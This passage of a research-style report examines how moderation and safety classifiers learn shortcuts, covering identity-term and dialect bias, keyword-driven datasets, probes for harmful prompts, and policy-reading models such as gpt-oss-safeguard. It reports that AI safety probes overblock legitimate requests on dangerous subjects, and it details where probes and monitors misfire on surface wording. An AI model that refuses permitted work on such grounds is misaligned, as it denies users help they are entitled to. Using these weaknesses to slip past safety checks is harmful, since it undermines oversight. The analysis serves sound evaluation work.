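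The language of the content also matters. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 language models on hate speech in Bangla and found widespread bias, frequent confusion between labels and strong sensitivity to small changes in the instructions. Larger models were not consistently more reliable, so a builder can't assume that a larger one will solve these problems.

Human annotators have biases too, but when their views differ, their labels visibly disagree. A single model labelling every post applies the same bias throughout, so the labels look consistent. The survey of abuse detection cites work from 2025 in which models labelling media bias showed different political leanings. Comparing labels from several models can expose such differences, but not a bias the models share.

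Builders can also measure a classifier's success by its agreement with another model instead of with people. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each of its own conversations for potential harm. On Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger model had flagged, and 94% of those it considered most urgent, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic has used the assessments to improve its other classifiers, and they have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But the 78% measures agreement with another model, so it does not fall if both models overlook the same kind of request.

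## What does a classifier learn when the examples carry misleading patterns?

When most training posts that contain a certain word are labeled positive, a classifier can lower its loss by treating the word as evidence of the category, even if the two are unrelated. Researchers call a pattern a *shortcut* when it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended category.

### How a shortcut forms

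Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced one shortcut to its source. At Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, they trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which annotators had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" unreasonably high toxicity scores. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was roughly

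0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

Suppose a classifier's only input were whether a comment contained this word. If it predicted the overall rate of 0.096 whether or not the word appeared, its average logistic loss on comments with the word would be 1.39. Predicting 0.58 for those comments would lower the loss to 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would then flag every comment that contains the word.

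A real classifier also has the rest of the comment, and an insult is usually better evidence of toxicity than the word "gay". But training doesn't make the classifier rely on the insult alone. An insult and an identity term that often occur together can share the weight, much as the two features that always occurred together in the drugs formula received equal weights. A test set from the same source contains the same pattern, so a classifier that relies partly on the identity term still scores well on it.

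### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each occurred in toxic comments and in comments overall. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "homosexual" was four times as common, while "atheist" and "feminist" were about equally common in both.

To restore the balance, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms, and labelled them all non-toxic without reading them. When they checked a sample of 1,000, 99.5% were non-toxic. Toxic comments tend to be short, so they balanced the terms within each range of lengths. Otherwise, most short comments containing "gay" would still have been toxic. As a control, they trained another version of the classifier with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained every version ten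 times.

They tested the classifiers on ordinary comments and on 77,000 artificial phrases, half of them toxic, made by inserting each identity term into the same sentences. The table gives the *AUC*, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The last column adds up how far each term's false-positive rate lies from the overall rate, so a lower number means the classifier treats the terms more equally.

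| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, identity phrases | Differences in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 |
| With passages containing the terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 |

The control shows that the improvement came from the identity terms rather than from having more data. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, so a builder who checked only that score would have missed both the problem and the improvement. But the differences between terms fell by only 29%, and results on artificial phrases don't measure how often the classifier misjudged real users. Years later, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) used the same comments to measure the same kind of false positive.

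### Dialect and the labels themselves

Dixon and colleagues attributed their classifier's mistakes to the mix of comments, not the labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a misleading pattern in the labels. They examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and used software to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). The more closely a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

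Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and measured how often it wrongly flagged tweets that annotators had considered harmless:

| Wrong prediction | AAE tweets | White-aligned English tweets |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive", smaller collection | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive", larger collection | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy did not show that the classifier was wrongly flagging harmless AAE tweets. On the smaller collection, it was 94.3% accurate on AAE tweets but only 87.5% on the others. Annotators had labelled 77% of that collection offensive, and probably an even larger share of its AAE tweets, so wrongly flagging the few harmless ones lowered accuracy only slightly.

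When Sap and colleagues applied the classifiers to other tweets, the classifiers rated AAE tweets as offensive or abusive about twice as often as white-aligned ones. On another set of tweets, from users who had reported their own race, the classifier trained on the smaller collection rated tweets by African Americans as offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white people. These comparisons rest on the assumption that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

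The researchers tested whether annotators were misreading the dialect by having crowd workers relabel 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each of three groups. One group saw only the tweets, another was also told the likely dialect, and the third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. In the group that saw only the tweets, 42.5% of answers said that an AAE tweet could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% among workers who were told the likely dialect and 30.1% among those encouraged to consider race. The share of answers saying that a tweet offended the worker personally fell significantly only in the race group, from 26.9% to 18.0%.

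Some of the original labels therefore probably reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect. But Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the workers, 75% of whom were white, may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how far the false alarms would have fallen. The problem extended beyond their two collections. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data.

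### Football in a dataset about abuse

Keyword searches for abusive posts can also create a shortcut. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examines a popular dataset of 16,165 tweets whose makers had searched for words that tend to accompany abuse. Many of the tweets discussed whether women should be football commentators, and these often contained sexist remarks.

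Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by *pointwise mutual information*, which here compares a word's frequency in abusive tweets with its frequency overall:

PMI = log [P(word | abusive) / P(word)]

The ratio in brackets is 6 for "gay" in the Wikipedia comments. In the football dataset, the four highest-ranking words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In another Twitter dataset, whose makers had chosen tweets almost at random, the top ten were all swear words, slurs and insults. Yet this is the larger collection in which Sap and colleagues found the link with dialect, so random sampling can remove an accidental topic without correcting the annotators' judgements.

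The researchers then ran a classifier trained on the football dataset on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most about 5% were. When they removed 25 irrelevant topic words from the data and retrained the classifier, its F1 on the original dataset fell from 0.80 to 0.75 because it had been relying on those words to detect abuse.

One account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier could also score well by recognising three people's style and favourite subjects. On five other abuse datasets, the same kind of classifier got an F1 of only 0.53 to 0.62. Some of that drop may have occurred because the datasets came from different websites and used different definitions of abuse.

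### Images of women in the DALL·E 2 filters

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator. For each category, OpenAI started with a few hundred positive and negative examples and used active learning to find more. It set the filters' thresholds to remove nearly all the bad images, even if that meant losing many good ones. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

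A model trained on the filtered images produced almost exclusively pictures of men for the prompt "a ceo", showing a stronger bias than a model trained on the unfiltered images. OpenAI found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

The company suggested that the original dataset might have contained more sexualised pictures of women, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more women than men. It also suggested that the classifiers might have been biased. The caption counts are consistent with both explanations, so they are weaker evidence of a shortcut than the football experiment. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later returned to the second explanation, mentioning biases that the filter might have learned in training.

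OpenAI corrected the balance by giving some of the remaining images more weight. It trained another classifier to tell whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and multiplied each image's training loss by

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gave an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight was 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images resembling those the filters tended to remove therefore counted more. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would respond to broad kinds of image instead of reproducing the filters exactly. Reweighting left the filters unchanged but brought the frequencies of both "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of their original values.

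### Shortcuts in current classifiers

These four cases date from 2017 to 2022, and their text classifiers were far simpler than those in use in 2026. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often current moderation systems misjudge identity terms, dialects or topics. But classifiers still learn shortcuts. In a 2026 study of AI-text detectors, Smirnov found that one flagged fluent human essays because their wording was predictable.

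Newer tests often check whether classifiers rely on another shortcut, alarming language. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared several safety classifiers on harmful prompts and harmless ones, some of which merely sounded harmful. One deployed classifier with 9 billion weights had an AUC of 0.94, but at a threshold where it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, it caught only 30% of the harmful ones. A classifier can therefore have a good AUC and still perform poorly at a practical threshold, although this result does not show that alarming words caused the errors.

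### How contrasting examples define a concept for a probe

Much of the recent evidence about shortcuts comes from probes. Their builders define a category with two contrasting sets of examples, an approach that goes back to *concept activation vectors*, which researchers at Google introduced in 2018. To define "striped" for an image model, a user supplies pictures of stripes and random pictures. A linear classifier then separates the activations the two sets produce, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept.

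A simpler version, which Llorente-Saguer and others use for harmful prompts, subtracts one average from the other:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Here μ₊ is the average activation for the harmful examples, and μ₋ is the average for the harmless ones. Dividing by the length of their difference gives v a length of 1. A new prompt with activation x gets the score v · x, which is higher the further x lies in the direction of v.

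The formula includes every average difference between the two sets, whether or not it relates to harm. Suppose activations had only two numbers, one for a dangerous request and one for a full stop at the end. If the harmful examples averaged (1,1) and the harmless ones (0,0), v would be (0.71, 0.71). A harmless instruction with a full stop would then score 0.71, the same as a dangerous request without one.

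Researchers often train probes on AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary ones. Llorente-Saguer points out that the AdvBench prompts all end with a full stop and most Alpaca prompts don't, so a probe could separate them almost perfectly by punctuation alone. Removing the final punctuation eliminates this shortcut, but researchers have to notice it first.

The direction also depends on where the builder reads the activations. Llorente-Saguer compared directions based on the whole prompt with directions based only on the final position, where the model is about to reply. The two kinds of direction were about 73° apart, yet both separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model has a single concept of harm or that training on the examples has found it.

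### Harmfulness or surface wording?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argued in *False Sense of Security* that safety probes mostly learn surface patterns. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two sets, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 43% on harmful prompts from unfamiliar sets. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar sets.

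The researchers also rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them. When a language model rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100%, so they had evidently been responding to the phrasing. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, the language models themselves classified at least 96% correctly. The models could therefore tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, but the probes had learned a different distinction from their training examples.

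The choice of training sets may have made these results worse. One harmful set consisted of questions, while the harmless set paired with it consisted of instructions. A probe could fit those labels by separating questions from instructions, and would then miss the harmful prompts in AdvBench, which are also instructions. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can't distinguish a probe that fails to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones from a probe that ranks them correctly but gives all new prompts lower scores.

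Llorente-Saguer got much better results with just 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, both made up of instructions. Across 12 small language models, the best type of probe had an average AUC of 0.98 on a test that included two sets of harmful prompts not used in training. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 80% of the harmful ones. The harmless prompts included some from XSTest, which has questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (that is, stop a running program).

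A probe can pass XSTest and still block harmless requests about truly dangerous subjects. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) adapted Llorente-Saguer's method for five larger models and tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing a malicious program instead of spreading it. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. With the same thresholds, they blocked at most 1.2% of the XSTest questions.

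XSTest puts alarming words into questions about harmless subjects, and these probes classified those questions as harmless. The harmful and harmless requests in each twin pair share a dangerous subject, so a probe has to distinguish them by what the user wants to do with it. The harmful request scored higher than its twin in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but scores overlapped too much across pairs for one threshold to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Choosing a new threshold using labelled pairs still left an average error rate of 23% to 33% across harmful and harmless requests.

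Schwarz also trained classifiers on the pairs themselves. The table shows their AUC on the 70 pairs, with each pair kept out of the training data while it was being tested:

| Input | Trained on broad sets | Trained on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's activations | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.98 to 0.995 |
| Counts of words or character sequences | 0.54 to 0.57 | 0.95 |

After training on broad sets, the probes did better than word-count classifiers, so they had learned more than vocabulary. Training on matched pairs taught them the distinction they had missed, and they also reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 on two other collections of pairs. But word-count classifiers did almost as well after the same training. Language models had written the pairs, so the harmless examples in the pairs may have shared characteristic wording that a classifier could have learned as a new shortcut.

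Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which pairs harmless questions with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. On types of question kept out of training, the probes had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 for the probes and to 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

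The probes' thresholds also transferred badly. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. The probes did transfer well to later versions of the models they had been trained on. When Tsatsos applied them unchanged to these versions, their AUC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03.

Builders can also improve a probe by changing what the model does with the examples. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), David and Fomin of the security company Zenity added a short instruction after each prompt, asking the model to classify it, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. They tested the probes on datasets left out of training, and the AUC was higher with the instruction in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, with average gains of up to about 0.04. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B"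 worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin conclude only that the activations become easier to separate across datasets, not that their probes detect real harmfulness.

### What better examples can repair

Adding counterexamples works best when the builder already knows the shortcut. Dixon and colleagues could collect harmless passages containing "gay" because they had a list of affected terms. Wiegand and colleagues likewise recommend adding random tweets about football, but warn that their dataset contains other misleading words. The new examples also need to resemble real inputs. If all the harmless examples with a certain word come from encyclopedia articles, a classifier may learn to treat encyclopedic prose as harmless and still flag the word in casual conversation.

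Reweighting needs no new examples. To bring the toxic share of comments containing "gay" in the Wikipedia data down from 58% to 9.6%, each harmless one would have to count about 13 times. That would weaken the link between the word and the label, but the classifier would still learn from the same few hundred harmless comments, and any wrong label among them would also count 13 times. Reweighting also can't help when there are no counterexamples to weight. Every Baidu Baike article in CensorshipDetector's training data was labelled "censored", so no choice of weights would have separated censorship from the website's style.

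Paired examples can remove shortcuts that nobody has identified. If both members of every pair have the same topic and length, neither feature predicts the label. But word counts succeeded on Schwarz's pairs, which suggests that any consistent difference between the members can still become a shortcut. Pairs also take a lot of work, because someone has to check that the two texts differ in the intended way and that both labels are right.

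None of these methods corrects a biased label. If annotators mistake harmless AAE tweets for abuse, adding more tweets labelled by the same annotators strengthens the shortcut. The builders need to have the tweets relabelled by people who understand the dialect, or at least know it is being used.

Some distinctions aren't in the text. A criminal and a security analyst with permission to study a malicious program might send the same request, and a classifier that receives only the request can't distinguish between them.

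## Can a written policy in the prompt replace training examples?

A *policy-reading model* receives the written policy in the same prompt as the content it judges, so anyone who obtains the prompt can read what the system is supposed to flag. The model must still work out how each sentence of the policy applies to a particular post, which it learned to do from earlier examples.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

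OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. Both are fine-tuned from gpt-oss, general language models that anyone can download. The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, or that a review site could write one on reviews that look fake. It recommends the method for new or changing harms, for which a builder may not have enough examples to train a good classifier. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for the model.

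OpenAI first developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company gave a model policies along with content to label, and rewarded it for matching the judgements of human experts. Training therefore still used examples, but they taught the model to apply a written policy rather than to recognise one category.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives scores before and after this kind of training. In the strictest test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The other two tests used OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and ToxicChat, a collection of users' messages to a chatbot.

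| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, larger | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss, smaller | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |

The 46.3% score is low partly because an answer counts as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly. With five policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI does not report how many policies it used, so the score can't be converted into an error rate for a single policy. Fine-tuning raised the share of fully correct answers by 12 to 14 percentage points over gpt-oss, so the ability to apply a written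 policy depended a good deal on training.

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a policy-reading model with only 3 billion weights, trained for the same purpose on far more data, about 54.1 million collected and generated samples. Its makers turned the labels of many datasets into yes-or-no questions so that datasets with incompatible categories could train one model. The model's F1 was 0.913 on the makers' own test of adapting to detailed categories, but only 0.13 when Majumdar and colleagues ran it on random Bluesky posts, because it raised so many false alarms.

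### Where trained classifiers still do better

OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. It gives no scores for this comparison, but a study of Chinese moderation data is consistent with the finding.

*CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) used posts from social platforms and public datasets, in categories including politically harmful content, bias and gambling. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled posts gave an average F1 of 0.842, compared with 0.803 for DeepSeek V3, the best general model without that training. On political content, the scores were 0.828 and 0.790 respectively. A more elaborate method, training a model to reason by analogy with similar cases, raised the average to 0.892.

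The fine-tuned models were trained on posts labelled in the same way as the test posts, so they could learn the annotators' unwritten conventions, which a general model had no access to. A platform that wants to reproduce its moderators' decisions may consider this a good reason to train a classifier. But if the moderators depart from the stated policy, a classifier can raise its score by copying those departures.

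The other reason to keep trained classifiers is that they use less computing power. OpenAI says safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier for chatbot conversations that learns one policy during training, reads no policy in use and writes no text. It therefore needs little enough computing power to score every message. To compare the classifier with other models on public benchmarks, the paper first filtered each benchmark for agreement with the classifier's policy, so that different definitions would not count as errors.

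### Policy text against past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench, a benchmark of 4,000 Bluesky posts, to compare guiding a model with the written policy and guiding it with examples of past moderation decisions. They liken the choice to the difference between legal systems based on codified rules and those based on precedent. The benchmark has one set each of random, labelled and similar unlabelled posts, and a fourth set of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. The fourth set contains no violations and is used to test for false alarms.

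The policy text had three parts: brief definitions of the labels, Bluesky's community guidelines, and detailed rules on what each label covers. Bluesky's rules for its human moderators are not public, so the researchers reconstructed the detailed rules by having a language model draft them, based mainly on documentation from Hive, whose software applies some of the labels.

With only the definitions, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. For example, the definition of "rude" mentions crude language, which could cover swearing at the weather, but the detailed rules exempt crude language that doesn't attack a person or group.

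For the other method, the researchers kept the brief definitions and added ten past examples of each label, along with ten safe posts. The table shows the results on random posts when they chose typical examples, which worked best:

| Model | Precision, policy | Recall, policy | F1, policy | Precision, examples | Recall, examples | F1, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
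| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

All of these F1 scores are well above the 0.22 that Bluesky's deployed system scored. Gemini's two scores are effectively equal, since catching one more of the roughly 27 violations would have raised F1 by about 0.02.

With examples, Gemma and GPT caught many more violations but also raised more false alarms. The examples didn't fit in a single prompt for Gemma, so it judged every post three times, once for each group of labels. Any of the three judgements could flag the post, which probably increased Gemma's false alarms.

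Using examples was also much slower and more expensive, especially because many of them included images. Gemma took about 6.5 times as long per post, and the cost of running GPT on the whole benchmark rose from about $63 to about $2,000.

### Typical examples and similar examples

The researchers tried three ways of choosing the past decisions. They picked posts at random from each label, picked the posts closest to the label's average embedding, or searched for the posts most similar to the one under review. One might expect the most similar cases to be the most useful, as they are to a lawyer looking for a precedent. In fact they produced the most false alarms:

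| Examples in the prompt | False-positive rate on random posts, ten models |
|---|---|
| Typical of each label | 13.6% |
| Random | 17.2% |
| Most similar to the post under review | 28.7% |

Much of the difference came from posts wrongly labelled "rude", of which there were 523 with typical examples and 1,247 with similar ones. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that similar examples led several models to match superficial words or images.

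The way they assembled the prompts makes this plausible. Suppose a user swears about a late train. The search finds ten similar posts that Bluesky labelled "rude", perhaps from people swearing at other passengers. It also finds ten safe posts, but these come from verified organisations, so the closest might be a news report about delays. The harmless complaint looks much more like the rude posts than the news report. The prompt contains no safe posts that resemble rude ones, such as other users' harmless swearing. Typical examples are less likely to resemble the complaint so closely.

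Mazzoni and Failla found that adding similar posts to the prompt as examples can help when the search for them can also return harmless posts. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read instructions and examples and return a choice or a score instead of generating text. For each post in a text version of ModerationBench, they retrieved the five most similar other posts, whatever their labels. With these examples, Jev's F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.79 and its AUC from 0.89 to 0.94.

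Two other features of that test favoured the examples. The examples carried the same researchers' labels that Mazzoni and Failla used for scoring, whereas Majumdar and colleagues had used Bluesky's decisions. The search also covered all four sets of posts together, so a university's post would tend to retrieve posts from other organisations, all of them safe. Part of the gain may have come from recognising the kind of account. Similar examples were less reliable for Laya, improving its AUC on the Bluesky posts but reducing it from 0.80 to 0.70 on a set of offensive and inoffensive tweets.

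Examples can also supplement a written policy. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev the labels and written descriptions of Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies and asked it to name the policy, if any, that a sentence violated. Its answers were exactly right 29% of the time, and 52% of the time when they added five similar past cases to the same text. For six large Reddit communities with their own rules, adding cases raised the figure from 53% to 65%.

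### When earlier training overrides the policy

Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a safety model fine-tuned on Meta's own list of harms. On random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured its F1 at 0.14 with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy instead. Llama 4 Scout, the general model they used as its base for comparison, scored 0.44 with the same policy.

The new policy changed Llama Guard's behaviour. The model flagged 4.5% of the posts from verified organisations, down from 15.3%. But among posts that Bluesky had already labelled, it caught only 61% of the violations, against 96% for Llama 4 Scout. It often allowed targeted insults and nudity it classified as non-explicit, although the policy defined both as violations.

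Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a fixed set of categories limits how far a prompt can redirect a model. This may be because a model that sees much the same categories throughout training can fit the labels without making much use of the text that defines them. The comparison between Llama Guard 4 and Llama 4 Scout doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because Llama Guard 4 is also much smaller. Shieldstral, whose training covered many different questions, caught nearly all the violations on Bluesky, but its false alarms were worse.

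An earlier version, Llama Guard 3, did especially badly on the Chinese data, with an F1 of 0.12 on politically harmful posts. Wu and colleagues attribute its weak results to the difference between its training data and real moderation material.

### Do models apply the criterion they are given?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether four language models could distinguish between offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions. Their *appearance* criterion covers prominent offensive language, but not mild, joking or quoted words. The *intention* criterion covers texts whose author supports harm, so it excludes news reports. The *demonstration* criterion covers methods or details that a reader could copy, but not requests for them.

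Each model judged every text under one criterion at a time. A model that gave the same verdict regardless of the criterion could still get many of these judgements right, so the researchers also scored them in pairs. If a text is unsafe under the intention criterion and safe under the demonstration criterion, a model passes only if it gives both answers. For criteria *a* and *b*, their measure is

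different-label pair accuracy = (texts with both answers correct) / (texts whose labels under *a* and *b* differ)

A model that ignored the criterion would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score 25%. On ToxicChat, the four models scored between 6% and 17% on texts whose intention and demonstration labels differed. One text was "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" It expresses a harmful intention but contains no method. Llama 3.1 labeled it unsafe under both criteria.

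The models also flagged too many texts under the appearance criterion, often because of mild or quoted words, and missed implicitly hostile texts. On Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of the texts that were unsafe in appearance but only 25% of those with harmful intent. It had caught 92% of unsafe texts when measured against the dataset's original labels, but those labels mix the criteria, so its weakness on harmful intent wasn't visible in that score.

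The correct answers in this test came largely from another model. The four datasets had no separate labels for the criteria, so the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to rate each text from 0 to 10 on six features. Fixed formulas then turned the ratings into labels. A text counted as unsafe in intention if

harm > 3, endorsement > 3 and endorsement − neutrality > 2

where the three ratings measure how far the text concerns harm, how far it approves or urges the act, and how neutral or critical the author is. A text rated 6 for harm, 5 for endorsement and 2 for neutrality is unsafe. If GPT-4.1 had rated its neutrality as 3, it would be safe. A one-point change in a model's opinion can therefore reverse the "correct" answer.

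Five people labelled 200 of the texts to check the derived labels. Their majority label matched the derived one for 82% of texts on appearance, 84% on intention and 98% on demonstration. If the errors were independent, both labels would be right for about 82% of the intention-demonstration pairs, so wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain scores below 20%.

But the 200 texts came from all four datasets, and the labels may be worse on ToxicChat than on the others. All four models were 63% or 64% accurate on demonstration in ToxicChat, compared with at least 76% in the other datasets. Zhang and colleagues found their main results held when they varied the thresholds, but they treat the labels as a diagnostic tool, not as the truth about each text. They also acknowledge that clearer instructions might help the models with borderline cases.

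### Filters built by labelling, rules and prompts

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) compared written instructions with examples from the point of view of the person building the filter. They asked 37 people without programming experience, mostly undergraduates, to imagine running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had drawn many comments. Each participant labelled 100 comments "keep" or "remove", and these became that person's test set.

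The participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order. One used active learning to select comments for them to label, then trained a simple classifier on those comments. Another removed comments that matched keyword rules they wrote. The third sent their written instructions to GPT-4.

Prompts produced the best filters, with an average F1 0.14 higher than labelling and 0.11 higher than rules. The advantage came from recall, which was more than 0.20 higher than with either alternative. Rules and prompts had similar precision, and rules were about 0.10 more precise than labelling. On average, the prompt filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and then improved little. The other filters kept improving but started much lower.

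The easiest method depended on what the participants knew about their own preferences. Labelling suited people who recognised unwanted comments when they saw them but could not easily describe them. Rules were easiest for avoiding a specific subject, such as a particular bombing. Prompts worked best for general preferences that people could already put into words. The participants had no clear overall favourite when asked which system they would use in real life.

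Many participants found it hard to refine their prompts. They struggled to explain the difference between a minor insult and a serious attack, or between a threat and a harmless use of "shoot". Some began listing forbidden words, which turned the prompt into something like a keyword rule. Many pasted in comments that the filter had misjudged as examples, and four people included more than five. But one participant pasted in an unwanted comment, and the filter still let it through.

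The experiment shows how much people can achieve in 15 minutes, and that time limit strongly favours a model that already knows what an insult is. The labelling system used a much simpler classifier, which had to learn each person's preferences from a few examples. The result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's finding about classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labels.

### What the written policy leaves open

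A model may apply the meaning it already associates with a category's name instead of the definition in the prompt. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tested this by reassigning the definitions in three codebooks (sets of labelling instructions) for political texts, so that category names appeared with different meanings. Models rarely followed the new definitions. Fine-tuning strengthened the link between names and their original meanings but did not reliably make models follow definitions more closely. A platform that gives "threat" an unusually narrow meaning may therefore get decisions based on the ordinary one.

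Human coders also rely on more than the written policy. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a codebook for identifying "credit claiming", in which politicians take credit for benefits to voters. After several rounds of training and codebook revisions, agreement among the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Independent coders who applied the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders had evidently learned things that the codebook leaves out, and a model given only the codebook lacks them too.

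Even a detailed policy can support opposite decisions. One Bluesky post read, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and cited the rule against promoting violence. Qwen 3.5, given the same policy, labelled it safe and cited the allowance for provocative political debate. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in such disagreements, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.27).

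A model's explanation may not show how it interpreted the policy. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote supporting rules only after each decision, so the quoted rules may not have determined the decision. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy.

An auditor can read a written policy and check whether it mentions codeine leaflets or political insults, without reconstructing the rule from thousands of labels. But the model's pretraining and fine-tuning examples still affect how it weighs two rules that both apply and how harsh an insult must be to count. These influences aren't visible in the prompt, and they can make the model's decisions differ from the written policy even when every prompt includes it.

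## What can an auditor infer by reading the training data?

A classifier's training data shows how its builders settled cases that the stated policy leaves open. Suppose a platform's drugs policy doesn't mention codeine leaflets, but the data contains 40 of them, all labelled negative. The builders evidently wanted the classifier to let such leaflets through. An auditor can collect these decisions and use them to predict what the classifier will flag. Those predictions need to be tested on the trained model, because a classifier may not reproduce the labels it was trained on.

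### A procedure for reading a dataset

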